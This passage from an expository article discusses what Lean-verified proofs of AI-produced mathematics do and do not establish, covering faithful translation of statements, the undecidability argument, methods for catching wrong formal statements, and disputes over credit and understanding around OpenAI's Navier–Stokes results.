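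Bastounis and colleagues accept that the Lean code shows the theorem to be correct, and they don't claim that the written proof is wrong. Their evidence is a reason to withhold trust from the written proof until people have checked it. OpenAI's *NavierStokesAndEuler*, the page for the code, describes formalisations of the papers' "results", which is a narrower description than some readers may have assumed. It doesn't mean that Lean checked each paper line by line.

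Mathematicians often use a paper's lemmas and methods as well as its main theorem, so a wrong lemma could mislead them even though the theorem is true. But the Lean proof is a complete argument, so someone who doubted the paper's lemma could use the formal one instead.

### Can a program always translate faithfully?

Bastounis and colleagues go further and argue that no program can translate mathematics faithfully in every case. They imagine a textbook passage that defines n as the smallest natural number for which a certain equation has no solution in natural numbers, sets r = 1/(n + 1), and states that (r + 1)² = r² + 2r + 1. The statement makes sense only if n exists. If the equation is x + y = n, no such n exists, because x = n and y = 0 is always a solution.

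Lean can still accept a translation. Mathlib's function for the smallest member of a set of natural numbers returns 0 when the set is empty, even though an empty set has no smallest member. So n becomes 0, r becomes 1, and the algebra works.

A faithful translator would have to recognise such cases and refuse to translate them. But no algorithm can decide in general whether an equation of this kind has a solution. If you had an oracle that could, you could use it to check n = 0, then n = 1, and so on until you found an equation without a solution, but if they all had solutions, you would never finish. The translator's task is therefore harder than the *halting problem* of deciding whether a given program ever stops. Bastounis and colleagues say that more elaborate examples make it harder than any given computational problem.

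The mathematics is convincing, but the practical conclusion is weaker than it sounds. The result rules out a translator that always reaches the right decision, but still allows one that sometimes stops and reports that it can't tell whether n exists. Bastounis and colleagues agree that a faithful translator would have to leave many cases undecided. Human translators would have to do the same. Similarly, provers have proved many theorems that people care about despite Turing's result about provability.

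As a simple precaution, the translator can also require a proof that n exists before using it. Nobody could supply one for x + y = n, so the faulty translation would fail.

The undecidability argument also has little to do with OpenAI's paper. The mismatches there arose because the model could choose another proof, and neither example involves an object that might not exist.

### Catching a wrong statement

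The most direct remedy is for a person to read the formal statement and its definitions. Buzzard says this is usually easy for a Lean expert. It works well for Fermat's Last Theorem and for papers that mostly use Mathlib's definitions. It is much less practical for the Hodge conjecture, where a reader would first need to understand thousands of lines of unfamiliar code.

A model can review the statement instead, but Meta's ATLAS project shows that this can fail badly. The project reported 45,000 verified declarations from 26 textbooks, and mostly relied on other AI systems to check that the translations were faithful. Bastounis and colleagues quote Lean users who disputed the results. In its paper, the project claimed to have formalised 56% of the target statements in one book, but Jack McCarthy couldn't find one without a fatal error. Brian Nugent looked at the algebraic geometry material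 and found that the proved results were exactly those already in Mathlib. These criticisms concern individual books, so they don't give an error rate for all 26.

Translating the Lean code back into English might make it easier to read, but that translation could contain mistakes too. A model might even add a condition that is missing from the Lean code because the intended theorem includes it.

Trying to disprove the statement can also expose a mistake in it, as Ringer and Kontorovich found with AlphaProof. A related test is to try to derive a contradiction from the assumptions alone. Success would show that no numbers satisfy them, which makes the theorem vacuous. Neither test can catch a true statement that is weaker than intended, such as the easy version of Erdős problem 124. An unexpectedly short proof may be the best warning in such a case.

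*Sanity lemmas* test a definition by proving simple facts that should hold if it is right. For a definition of prime numbers, you might prove that 2 is prime and that 1 and 4 aren't. For the smallest sporadic group, you could prove that it has 7,920 elements. A definition that fails such a test is wrong, but one that passes may still contain an error. For instance, a definition of "prime" that wrongly included 9 would pass all three prime-number tests above.

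Another approach is to fix a trusted statement before the prover starts. Reservoir's *Lean Eval* describes a benchmark in which people write each statement once, and a solution counts only if comparator accepts it. Comparator can't correct a mistake in the trusted statement, so it would have accepted Aristotle's proof if the easy version of problem 124 had been the official one. The benchmark also makes Tau Ceti available alongside Mathlib, so a statement that used one of Tau Ceti's definitions would be only as reliable as that definition.

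Two people could formalize a statement independently and ask a prover to show that their versions are equivalent. But this check is useful only before either version has a proof, because any two proved theorems are logically equivalent, even if they are unrelated. For example, Lean can prove that there are infinitely many odd numbers and that there are infinitely many primes, so it can also prove that the two statements are equivalent. Comparing definitions is more informative. If two people define the same group separately, a proof that their definitions always describe the same object is evidence that both are right, unless both people made the same mistake.

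### Importance, credit and understanding

A formal statement can match an official problem exactly and still not address the question most experts care about. The Navier–Stokes problem is whether a flow that follows the equations can "blow up", or become infinitely fast at some point. The official problem includes versions in which an external force acts on the fluid, and OpenAI proved that blow-up can occur in these. As Howlett explains in *Did OpenAI solve the wrong Navier-Stokes problem?*, most experts want to know whether it can occur without one. Three mathematicians have since proved that removing the force from OpenAI's construction also removes the blow-up, so OpenAI's method can't answer that question.

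Opinions differ on how much this matters. Luis Silvestre, a mathematician at the University of Chicago, told Howlett that the official problem is settled but "the most important problem is unsolved". Diego Córdoba, who has spent years on versions of the problem with an external force, replied that all known fluids are under some external force. But the force in OpenAI's proof is highly contrived and unlike anything in nature. Lean can't help settle this disagreement, because both sides accept the theorem.

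A formal proof also doesn't show who deserves credit for a result. Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa had developed a method for building forces that cause blow-up. On 7 September, Tristan Buckmaster and Levent Alpöge announced results based on that method, and OpenAI announced its own result less than a day later, which led to a heated dispute. According to Computational Complexity (2026), Buckmaster and Alpöge made three results public with Lean proofs but held back a fourth because its Lean verification hadn't finished. A Lean proof can support a claim to have reached a result by a certain date, but it doesn't record whose ideas made the result possible.

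Credit is even harder to assign for OpenAI's 722 papers, because they list only the company as author. In *Human skepticism and formal verification* (Proofs and Prompts, 2026), the mathematician Benjamin Friedman calls this highly unusual and objects that it leaves the mathematicians who worked for OpenAI anonymous.

Friedman believes results that Lean has verified, but regards this as basically an appeal to authority. Mathematicians usually convince themselves of a claim by trying to break it. For example, you might test the claim that a straight line crosses a circle at most twice by trying to picture a third crossing. Failing gives you some idea of why the claim is true. Bastounis and colleagues make a similar point about the Riemann hypothesis. People want to know whether it is true, but they also hope that a proof will bring ideas they can use elsewhere, and few would look for those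 ideas in millions of lines of Lean.

Friedman once described a research problem to a well-known mathematician, who quickly identified conditions the result would need. Friedman and an adviser had taken several months to find the same conditions. Friedman attributes the mathematician's speed to years of forming mental pictures and looking for faults in them, and nobody gets that practice from reading that Lean has accepted a theorem.
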